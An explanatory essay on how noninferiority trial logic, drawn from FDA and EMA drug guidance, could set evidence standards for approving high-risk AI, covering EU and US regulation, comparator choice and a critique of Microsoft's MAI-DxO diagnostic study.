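# What comparative evidence regulators should demand before approving high-risk AI

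## Background: noninferiority trials and the approval of AI

A noninferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most a set amount worse than an established one. Investigators choose that amount, called the noninferiority margin, before the trial starts. Drug regulators have long approved medicines on this kind of evidence, mostly for diseases that already have an effective treatment. The same reasoning might apply to high-risk AI, meaning AI whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights. These systems usually replace or work alongside existing staff or software, such as a radiologist, a triage nurse or an older program. A regulator therefore has to decide how well a system must perform compared with what people use now, and how much proof the developer must provide.

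### How a trial compares two treatments

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to treatments. With enough patients, the groups end up similar in age, severity of illness and anything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody measured. If one group then does clearly better, the treatment is the most likely reason. The simplest comparison is with a placebo, which looks like the treatment but contains no active ingredient. Many patients recover on their own, and many feel better because they expect to, so the placebo group shows roughly what would have happened without the drug.

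The people in that group go without treatment, though, which is sometimes indefensible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews both drugs and medical devices, treats ethics as the usual reason for a noninferiority trial. Its guidance to drug companies, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), takes its rule from E10, an international guideline agreed by regulators and industry. Under that rule, a placebo is generally inappropriate when an available treatment prevents death or irreversible injury. E10 allows exceptions, such as when the standard therapy is so toxic that many patients have refused it. When patients risk only discomfort, researchers may still ask them to accept a placebo, provided nobody pressures them and they understand what treatment they are delaying.

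Researchers can sometimes use a placebo even when a treatment already exists. They give every patient the standard therapy and add either the new drug or a placebo. Trials with this design have shown that several heart failure drugs work, but the design only measures what a drug adds to standard therapy. If the new drug is meant to replace an old one that saves lives, the trial has to compare the two directly, with the old drug as the active comparator.

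### Reading the result

Chance affects the result of every trial, so statisticians report a range around the difference they measured, usually the 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference.

Investigators in a superiority trial start from the assumption that the new treatment is no better than its comparator, and try to reject it. Against a placebo, they succeed if the whole confidence interval for the drug's advantage lies above zero. In one of the FDA's illustrations, a drug has an estimated benefit of 2 and the interval's lower end is at 1, so the drug works and its effect is at least 1. In another, the estimate is again 2 but the lower end falls below zero, so the trial has shown neither that the drug works nor that it is useless. The interval is too wide to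 tell, but a larger trial might resolve the question.

The same gap explains why nobody can establish that two drugs are alike by running a superiority trial and finding no difference. A trial with a dozen patients would find no difference between almost any two drugs. Noninferiority trials deal with this by reversing the starting assumption. Write C for the effect of the comparator (the control), T for the effect of the test drug and M for the margin. The FDA's two hypotheses are then:

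- Inferior: C − T ≥ M. The test drug falls short by the margin or more.
- Noninferior: C − T < M. The test drug may fall short, but by less than the margin.

The investigators start by assuming that the new drug falls short of the control by at least M, and they have to disprove it. They succeed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall, C − T, is below M. A drug whose true shortfall is exactly M has about a 2.5% chance of passing. The company bears the burden of proof, and a small, uninformative trial will usually fail.

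Suppose an established antibiotic cures 80% of patients in a trial, a new one cures 78%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 5.6 points. The new antibiotic fails because the upper end exceeds 5, even though the measured difference is only 2 points. With 4,000 patients in each group and the same cure rates, the interval is half as wide, running from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. The new antibiotic now passes, but the trial also shows that it is worse than the old one, because the whole interval is above zero.

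An equivalence trial has a margin on both sides. In *Through the looking glass*, a statisticians' introduction to these designs, Schumi and Wittes (2011) give two typical uses: checking that a generic drug matches the original and that batches of a vaccine are consistent. The whole confidence interval for the difference between treatments, often a 90% interval in practice, must fit between minus the margin and plus the margin. A new drug that turned out much better than the old one would fail this test but easily pass a noninferiority test.

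The table applies these readings to five invented results, given in percentage points. The margin is 5 points, and for simplicity every interval is a 95% interval.

| Interval for control minus test | Noninferior? | Equivalent? | Better or worse than the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −1 | Yes | No | Shown to be better |
| −3 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Neither shown |
| −2 to 6 | Not shown | Not shown | Neither shown |
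| 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Shown to be worse |
| 2 to 8 | Not shown | Not shown | Shown to be worse |

The fourth row often confuses readers. Schumi and Wittes give a similar case, with a margin of 3 and a shortfall somewhere between 1.5 and 2.7, and call the drug both "non-inferior" and "inferior". It is non-inferior because the shortfall is smaller than the margin, and inferior because the shortfall is greater than zero. So "noninferior" on a label does not mean "as good as". According to the FDA, a successful noninferiority trial shows that the new drug is effective, but only rarely supports a claim that it is equivalent or even similar to its comparator.

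Doctors may have good reasons to want a drug that could be slightly less effective. Schumi and Wittes mention tuberculosis prevention, where a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects might be worth a small loss of protection. Deciding how much loss to accept is partly a medical judgement. The noninferiority margin can never exceed M1, the whole benefit the comparator is assumed to have over no treatment, and it is usually M2, the largest loss of that benefit judged acceptable.

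When a drug beats a placebo in a well-run trial, that result alone is evidence that the drug works. A noninferiority result, even with a sensible margin, is evidence of this only if the comparator worked in that trial, which a trial without a placebo group does not measure. The two drugs could have similar results because both worked or because neither did. Statisticians therefore want evidence of assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect a difference of a given size if one exists.

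This FDA guidance covers only the effectiveness of drugs and biological products, and expressly gives no advice on using noninferiority designs to evaluate safety. A regulator could use the same calculations to test whether an AI system causes more harm than current practice, but the guidance does not endorse that use. Noninferiority designs are already used for medical devices. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, cites a review of orthopaedic device trials presented to FDA advisory panels, in which 13 of 20 randomised trials used the design.

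### Who reviews AI before release

Regulators review AI before release mostly when it is part of a product that already needed review. In the US, the clearest case is software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that flags possible tumours on a scan. Most such devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the company argues, often without a new clinical trial, that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. So the FDA already normally admits medical AI by comparing it with an existing device, but "substantially equivalent" is a legal standard, and a company can meet it without passing any of the statistical tests above.

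The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies more broadly. It classes a stand-alone AI system as "high-risk" if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires an outside assessment. For medical devices, that assessment is done by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products under EU law. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who puts the line at roughly Class IIa and above (the EU's middle and upper risk classes for devices), plus most laboratory diagnostics. On that reading, software that diagnoses disease from scans and AI that controls the dose in an infusion pump would be high-risk, but simple devices that manufacturers certify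 themselves would not.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. For most of the listed stand-alone uses, the provider does the assessment itself. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify a comparator.

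Almost none of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June: 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, then approved the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

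Medical device manufacturers wanted to answer only to the device regulations, and Parliament supported them during the negotiations. But the law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the deal of 7 May 2026 contains no carve-out for the sector, so medical AI remains subject to both the AI Act and the device rules. To reduce duplication, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where product law protects people at least as well and overall protection would not fall. Accounts differ on the legal instrument. DLA Piper, another law firm, says the Commission would use delegated acts, while Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* says implementing acts.

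A separate reform of the device regulations could still reverse this. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk regime and handling AI within ordinary device certification. Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the Commission's text. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, objected the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could endanger patients, though some of its members sell such checks. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, told Medical Device Network that responsible manufacturers were already doing most of what the AI Act demands. He did not want its rules on human oversight left unsettled during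 the move. The safest assumption for a company planning a trial now is that some regulator will want the evidence by August 2028, under one law or the other.

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are the most capable available or close to it, fall largely outside this system. As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the US requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing one. The AI Act does require companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises this work but doesn't issue licences. A product built on such a model can still count as high-risk if a company sells it for one of the uses the Act covers.

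In the US, an executive order asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order does not give the government power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what standard, if any, a model has to meet.

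Members of Congress have proposed going further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. This power would apply once something has gone wrong, and it would not require a standard of proof for release.

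A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate comes closest to an approval regime. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report, based on aides and others close to the talks, that the bill would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how far this power would extend. A company could challenge a decision in federal court, so officials would need evidence that could hold up there. The senators had not yet decided who would run the tests to produce that evidence.

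## What the developer must prove

The law must decide who loses when test results are unclear, no matter who runs the tests. In a noninferiority comparison, the developer loses, because the test starts by assuming that the product is worse by at least a set margin (the null hypothesis). A safety test can likewise start by assuming that the product increases harm by at least a set margin.

American drug law originally put the burden of proof on the government. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but companies did not need permission to sell them. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes Clark Stanley, who sold a liniment as snake oil until government chemists tested it in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil. He paid a $20 fine. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces how Congress added review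 before sale in the 1930s and then, in 1962, required companies to prove that their drugs work.

When the regulator has to prove harm, a company gains by not looking for it, because without a trial nobody has evidence against the product. A company that has to make the case for its product gains from running a larger and better trial. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies this argument to AI. Drug companies produce evidence because they can't sell without it, whereas rich technology companies often budget for fines every year.

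### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose a program now in use finds 87 of 100 cancers, and a new one finds 84 of a different 100. The gap of 3 could easily be luck, and an ordinary significance test would show no significant difference. That result doesn't establish that the two programs are about equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from about −7 to 13 percentage points. The new program could be somewhat better or much worse. If the margin is 5 points, the new program fails because the interval extends past it.

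The same data would lead to opposite decisions under the two burdens of proof. The new program would stay on sale if the regulator had to show that it was worse, because the regulator could not do so, but a regulator who presumed it was worse would reject it.

Trials of this size often miss large differences. If the new program really found only 77% of cancers, 10 points fewer than the old one, a trial with 100 cancers in each group would show no significant difference more than half the time. Equally good programs would also usually fail the noninferiority test. If both programs really found 87%, the new one would pass only about one time in five. For a 90% chance of passing, the developer would need about 950 cancers in each group. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, that means screening about 190,000 people per group. Using stored scans with known diagnoses would be much cheaper,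 and running both programs on the same scans usually reduces the number needed.

### Better than nothing, not much worse, not more harmful

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), open for comment until May 2026, distinguishes three aims, each with a counterpart in AI.

Drug companies usually want to show what the agency calls absolute efficacy, meaning that the new drug works better than no treatment. For AI software that warns nurses about possible sepsis, the equivalent claim is that patients do better than they would if the same nurses worked without the warnings.

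Relative efficacy is a stronger claim. It means that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than an acceptable amount. The EMA commonly expects developers to show this when losing too much of the older drug's benefit would cause serious, long-term or irreversible harm. Errors by high-risk AI can by definition cause serious harm, so its developers should normally have to show that it is not much worse than current practice.

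The remaining aim, non-inferior safety, is to show that the drug does not increase the risk of a side effect by an unacceptably large amount. The drug can be compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. Similarly, the developer of a telephone triage system might have to show that it tells people with heart attacks to stay at home at most slightly more often than nurses do. Showing this takes more cases when such failures are rarer.

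A product can succeed on one claim and fail on another. A new program might find as many cancers as the old one but send twice as many healthy people for biopsies. The EMA lets companies pursue several aims in one trial, as long as they account for the added chance of a lucky result. Each additional test raises the chance of a false claim if the developer can advertise whichever test it passed, but not if it must pass them all. The regulator should therefore name the required claims before the trial starts.

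On scientific grounds, the EMA prefers a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, the existing drug or a placebo. Such a trial can directly measure both absolute and relative efficacy, but giving some patients a placebo is often hard to justify. AI developers can avoid much of this problem by testing on stored records, since nobody's care depends on the result. They can give the same scans to the new program, the old program and radiologists working alone. However, this only measures how well each reads scans, not what happens to patients afterwards.

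### When a comparison is not enough

If the current program finds only 50 of every 100 cancers, a new one that finds 48 may well be noninferior, but a regulator might reasonably want neither. Where current practice is poor, the developer must therefore also show that the new program meets an absolute minimum standard of performance.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't set a number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system does the job it was designed for. European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on the subject, but the researchers expect it to deal mainly with procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers. Providers must list their measures of accuracy, justify them and report the expected results,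 including for relevant groups of people, but they don't have to meet a threshold chosen by anyone else.

A useful minimum has to cover each kind of error separately, because a single accuracy percentage can mislead. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 people in every 1,000 had melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate. A regulator could instead require, for example, that an app find at least 80% of melanomas and flag no more than 10% of harmless moles.

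The developer should bear the burden of proof here as well. If a program found 84 of 100 melanomas, the confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 76% to 90%, so the developer has not yet shown that it meets an 80% minimum.

Sometimes the developer should have to show that its product is better than the existing one. The EMA recommends against a noninferiority trial without a placebo group when researchers doubt that trials in the disease can reliably detect differences between treatments. If they can't use a placebo, showing that the new drug beats the existing one may be the only feasible way to prove that it works. A regulator might also demand superiority when a product has a new drawback that equal performance would not justify, such as continuous video recording of patients.

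Some researchers would make superiority a general rule. *A New Approach to Psychiatric Drug Approval in Europe* proposes that, where effective drugs already exist, a new one should beat a placebo, be noninferior to an existing drug and also beat an existing drug on a specific outcome, which could be effectiveness, safety or acceptability to patients. For AI, this rule would keep out products that add nothing for patients. It could also keep out a program that reads scans as well as a radiologist and whose only advantage is that it works overnight in a hospital with no radiologist on duty. For that reason, requiring superiority of every product seems too strict.

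### Does the law allow a comparative standard?

The FDA has faced a legal objection to comparing drugs at all. US law requires a company to provide substantial evidence that its drug will have the effect it claims, but the provision doesn't mention other drugs. Critics therefore complained that M2, the largest acceptable loss of the older drug's benefit, was a comparative standard that Congress had never enacted. Industry also objected that M2 was vague and subjective, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, but the FDA kept it in 2016 without redefining it.

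In its guidance, the FDA answers the legal complaint by quoting its 1995 *Statement Regarding the Demonstrations of Effectiveness of Human Drug Products and Devices*. Manufacturers had been complaining that officials expected new products, especially the riskiest devices, to be more effective than those already on sale. The statement says new products don't have to be more effective, and companies don't necessarily have to compare them with existing ones. But for diseases that are life-threatening or can cause irreversible harm, and for contagious diseases that seriously endanger other people, the agency considered it "essential" that a new therapy be as effective as approved ones.

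In practice the FDA has been more flexible than that wording suggests. When it reviewed reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, it asked the company to show that the drug kept at least half of the older drug's benefit. The 1995 policy also allowed exceptions for patients whom existing drugs don't help. The FDA approved atovaquone for people with an AIDS-related pneumonia who could not tolerate the standard therapy, although it was less effective than that therapy in patients generally.

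A policy statement gives the FDA a weaker basis for requiring a comparison than a provision in the Act would. The FDA can also argue that it must weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, and that it considers the adequacy of existing treatments when it does so. Legislators writing an approval law for AI could avoid a dispute over the regulator's authority by stating when a comparison is mandatory.

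Some commentators wanted the FDA to go much further. The Health Care Blog's *FDA Should Add a Comparative Effectiveness Arm to Final Trials* (2011) argues that adding a group to a planned trial is the cheapest way to learn how a new drug compares with old ones. It was a reply to Gottlieb, a physician who later ran the FDA. Gottlieb had warned that compulsory comparisons would slow approvals, and disclosed that he advised and invested in drug companies. Many companies were already making such comparisons. HMP Global Learning Network's *Comparative Efficacy Data and Drug Approval United States* describes a study of 197 new drugs, 51% of which had comparative data at the time of approval. The share rose to 70% when researchers left out drugs for rare diseases and for conditions with no existing treatment. Some of the demand for comparative evidence comes from those who pay for drugs. *The use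 of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* notes that reimbursement bodies in Germany and several other countries use it when they negotiate prices.

An AI version of the 1995 policy would require comparison with current practice wherever errors can kill or cause irreversible harm. Software that detects strokes and AI that controls infusion pumps would clearly qualify. Some harms outside medicine are also hard to undo, such as a wrongful imprisonment that began with a false face match. The policy's exception for contagious disease protects people who never took the drug. The nearest AI equivalent is harm to third parties, such as the victims of malware that a criminal wrote with a model's help. For less serious uses, the developer would only have to prove that the product works as claimed.

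The atovaquone exception could apply to AI too. A regulator might approve a scan reader that is worse than a radiologist, but only for clinics that have no radiologist. It would then have to stop well-staffed hospitals from buying the same software to save money.

### How many trials

One successful trial can be a fluke, so in 1995 the FDA ordinarily wanted a second study to replicate a drug result, though it accepted a single large trial at many sites if the results were strong. In June 2026 the FDA issued a draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It moves the default from two trials to one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which had previously been the exception, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The public could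 comment on the draft until 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

A company with a single trial can meet the proposed standard in two main ways. It can add strong evidence from related trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or the trial can be highly persuasive on its own, with a meaningful outcome, a broad range of patients and largely consistent results across subgroups. Early research on the drug can then serve as confirmation. The FDA may also demand a stricter statistical threshold if the drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, for example because scientists don't understand its mechanism well.

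Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate AI products are acceptable and the other 900 are worse than their comparators by exactly the margin. Each acceptable product has a 90% chance of passing a trial, and each of the others has a 2.5% chance.

| Trials each product must pass | Acceptable products approved | Unacceptable products approved | Share of approvals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | about 22 | 20% |
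| Two | 81 | fewer than 1 | under 1% |

The second trial prevents nearly all the wrong approvals, but it also raises the number of good products rejected from 10 to 19.

The case for two trials is stronger when the developer has shown only noninferiority. The FDA generally considers superiority over a randomised comparison group strong evidence. It is more cautious about noninferiority trials because they assume, without testing it, that the comparator worked. It finds them credible when the comparator has had a large and consistent effect in similar trials.

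Developers of medical AI might avoid a second trial because US law treats their products as devices. In 1995 the FDA said it routinely accepted single studies of devices whose mechanism follows from their design and whose performance engineers can largely verify in laboratory tests. That makes sense for a hip implant, but nobody can predict from a neural network's design how it will read scans from an unfamiliar hospital. One live trial may still be enough if the developer also shows good results on stored cases from hospitals that were not involved in training the system or in the trial.

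### For and against drug-style approval

All of this assumes that a regulator should be able to refuse an AI product. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that the testing and the veto strengthen each other. Because firms need the regulator's permission, they test more than they otherwise would and follow its preferred methods. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

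For the system to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product and the firm, know roughly which harms to look for, and see whether the firm has run the tests. Drugs and medical AI with a fixed purpose mostly meet these conditions, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier models do. The original test results may no longer apply once customers train a model further or connect it to new tools. Testers also tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

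Enforcement also requires staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of frontier AI. Even drug companies don't always do the further studies they promise. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules for AI might teach regulators how to run stricter ones. They also point out that learning this way is risky, because the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from.

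Others were readier to recommend requiring approval. Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, note that governments already license air travel, power generation and banking. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that developers might eventually need permission both to train a frontier model and to release it. If tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. Belfield expects the burden to be light, because only a few companies can afford such training, and only once or twice a year. He acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the computing power developers need. Carpenter and Ezell add that cheaper training could bring in many small developers with fewer resources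 for rigorous testing and reporting.

Opponents emphasise delay and cost. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments beforehand, so a regulator can't save much by deciding faster. Delay can also harm patients. In a country with 10,000 new cancers a year, if a program would find 3 more in every 100, each year of delay would leave 300 more cancers undetected. A noninferiority standard reduces this problem compared with requiring every product to be superior, but a good product can still fail by bad luck or because its developer could not afford a large enough trial.

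Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against licensing in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. Carpenter and Ezell observe that such critics often prefer self-regulation, legal duties of care and lawsuits, and reply that many industries have these as well as approval. Lawsuits also come after the injury, and the injured person usually has to prove what caused it.

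In July 2026 the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there would be no formal licensing of AI, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But the government had already kept a model off the market in practice. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the US. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks.

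The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval of AI. It expects such a system to favour established companies and to let governments punish firms they dislike. But it judged the informal American system worse in some ways, because nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A formal process would at least require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

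Established companies have an advantage even without formal licensing. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that, in September 2026, large AI companies had read the government's unpublished testing framework but most open-source developers had not. The next month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. If regulators published the comparator, the margin and the required claims in advance, small developers would know what they had to prove, though they would still have to pay for the trial.

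## Choosing what to compare the AI with

Publishing the comparator in advance helps only if the comparator is good, because an easy one lets a poor product pass. For drugs, the FDA wants an active comparator with a well-defined effect. The obvious choice is a drug that earlier trials have tested against a placebo, because those trials show roughly how much good it does.

Unless regulators know that the existing product works, similar results may only mean that neither product does. If nurses ignore a hospital's sepsis alerts and would ignore a new program's alerts too, the new program could pass a large trial even with a tiny margin for doing worse than the current system.

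Overestimating the benefit of a comparator can also lead a regulator to approve a harmful AI system. Suppose a regulator believes that a telephone triage service prevents 10 deaths per 10,000 calls, and would accept an AI replacement that resulted in up to 5 more deaths per 10,000 calls than the service. If the service really prevents only 2, the AI system could pass despite resulting in almost 3 more deaths per 10,000 calls than having no service.

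Trials of an established treatment can disagree. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no effect, although all the others favoured the drug. The FDA warns that leaving out a trial like this can exaggerate the drug's benefit, and that an unexplained failure to show an effect may rule the drug out as a comparator. The same caution makes sense when the comparator is human performance. If radiologists found 90% of cancers in one study and 75% in another, a developer should have to explain the difference before relying on either figure.

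When similar drugs differ clearly in how well they work, the FDA suggests comparing a new one with the best of them. CORE-MD, an EU-funded consortium that advises device regulators, takes a similar view in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025). It recommends that a new high-risk device normally be compared with the best proven treatment in a randomised trial. If that treatment is a drug, patients should get the most effective one available, at a proper dose. If similar devices are already on sale, the manufacturer should have to show that the new one is at least as safe and effective as the state of the art. The consortium would accept less evidence at first for a breakthrough device that meets a serious need, as long as the manufacturer then completes further studies.

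These recommendations are mainly about implants such as heart valves and artificial joints, and the consortium published its advice on AI separately. Manufacturers also usually provide much less evidence than the consortium recommends. It reviewed 641 studies of 114 high-risk devices and found that only 19% of the cardiovascular studies, 9% of the orthopaedic studies and 29% of the diabetes studies were randomised trials.

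"Best proven treatment" is a sensible default for AI too, because patients may give it up when a hospital switches to AI. But it has to mean the best treatment those patients could get, which in a remote clinic may be a nurse with a phone line to a hospital.

The invented figures below show how much the result depends on what the AI is compared with. A new program finds 84% of cancers, the margin is 5 percentage points, and the trial is large enough that chance can be ignored.

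| Comparator | Cancers found | New program's shortfall | Noninferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest program already approved | 76% | −8 points | Yes |
| Average radiologist | 82% | −2 points | Yes |
| Specialist breast radiologist | 88% | 4 points | Yes |
| Average radiologist using a good program | 91% | 7 points | No |

### What each comparator can show

Comparing a service with and without the AI shows whether the AI adds anything. This comparison suits a tool that does a job nobody does now, such as checking every patient's heart rhythm overnight. A developer can make the tool look more useful than it is by testing it in a hospital with unusually few nurses, or by comparing this year's patients with last year's when the hospital has also hired more staff. Fraser and colleagues advise against using past patients as the comparison group, except for a life-saving device when those patients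 had no other options.

A live randomised trial is expensive because it may need thousands of patients. Fraser and colleagues cite an estimate of the number needed to test coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. A trial that measures an indirect sign of success needs 150 to 300 patients, but one that counts outcomes patients care about typically needs 1,500 to 3,000. An AI trial that counted deaths or strokes could easily be as large.

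If the AI will replace people, the developer might compare it with the average practitioner. Matching that average would support the claim that a typical patient would be about as well off after the switch. The easiest way to cheat is to choose the wrong practitioners, for example by asking family doctors to read scans that radiologists normally read. The regulator should ask who handles these cases now and have the developer recruit a random sample of those practitioners. This takes more effort than emailing colleagues, and the developer has to pay the participants.

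Comparing the AI with a strong practitioner is a harder test and supports a bolder claim, such as that a hospital could use the AI instead of calling a specialist. Specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, so developers may test only two or three, and one of them could perform below their usual standard. A developer could also choose an eminent professor who rarely sees patients. Either could make the AI look better than it is. Testing 20 doctors and comparing the AI with the top score has the opposite effect, because the top scorer was probably a little lucky and would do worse on new cases. The researchers should choose the strong practitioners by their record, or by their results on a separate set of cases.

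Comparing practitioners who use the AI with the same kind of practitioners working alone suits any product sold as an assistant. Drug trials do something similar when they add a new medicine or a placebo to standard therapy. A developer can make the AI look more helpful than it would be in practice by training the users for days, or by giving them more time per case than they get at work. Each practitioner can do every case twice, with and without the AI, which avoids recruiting a second group but doubles the work. The two attempts need to be some weeks apart so that practitioners forget the cases.

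In a hospital where radiologists already use AI, a program meant to work alone should have to match radiologists using the existing software. In the table, the new program beats the average radiologist working alone but finds 7 fewer cancers in every 100 than the radiologist with software. If the hospital switched to the new program, patients would be worse off, even though the developer could truthfully advertise that its program outperforms radiologists.

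An approved AI system is the cheapest comparator, because both programs can process the same stored scans in a few hours and nobody has to recruit a doctor. The comparison can show only that the new program is not much worse than the old one, so someone must already have shown that the old one helps. A developer could also make the new program look better by choosing the weakest program on the market, an outdated version of a good one, or a good one with poor settings. Most diagnostic programs have an adjustable threshold for raising an alarm, and setting it too high makes the program miss more disease. This is like testing a new drug against half the usual dose of an old one. Quality can also slip over repeated approvals, because each new program may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

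### What Microsoft's study shows

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The AI and human physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and they scored 47%. These gaps are wide enough for the AI to pass with any reasonable margin, so the meaning of the result depends almost entirely on the comparator.

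The physicians in the study were generalists. According to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, hospitals normally send cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams from several departments, and none of those took part. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI diagnoses such cases better than a generalist with reference materials. That could matter a great deal in a town with no specialist, but it isn't evidence that a hospital could do without its specialists.

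In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the study. They recruited 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience and barred them from using search engines, other online medical sources and AI, because the journal's cases are online and a search might have turned up the answers. Those physicians were right 19.9% of the time. The generalists in the *Science* study, who could consult references, did almost twice as well. The cases and physicians may also have differed, but the earlier figure probably understated how well a generalist does at work.

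The choice of cases mattered too. The journal picks them because they are difficult and instructive, and every patient in the earlier study was seriously ill. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the AI would diagnose disease in healthy people. A system that suggested a rare illness for every patient might do well on these cases but cause many needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases in the *Science* study are a better guide to everyday practice, and on those the AI's lead shrank from 47 points to 33, which is still very large.

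A less obvious worry is that AI models also ran the simulation. In the earlier version, one model answered questions from the case file and made up plausible results for tests that the real doctors had never ordered. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model did the grading. Microsoft's own physicians checked 112 of its grades and disagreed with only five, four of which they thought were too strict. Biased grading therefore doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead. But doctors aren't used to working by typing questions into a chat window, where they can't observe the patient.

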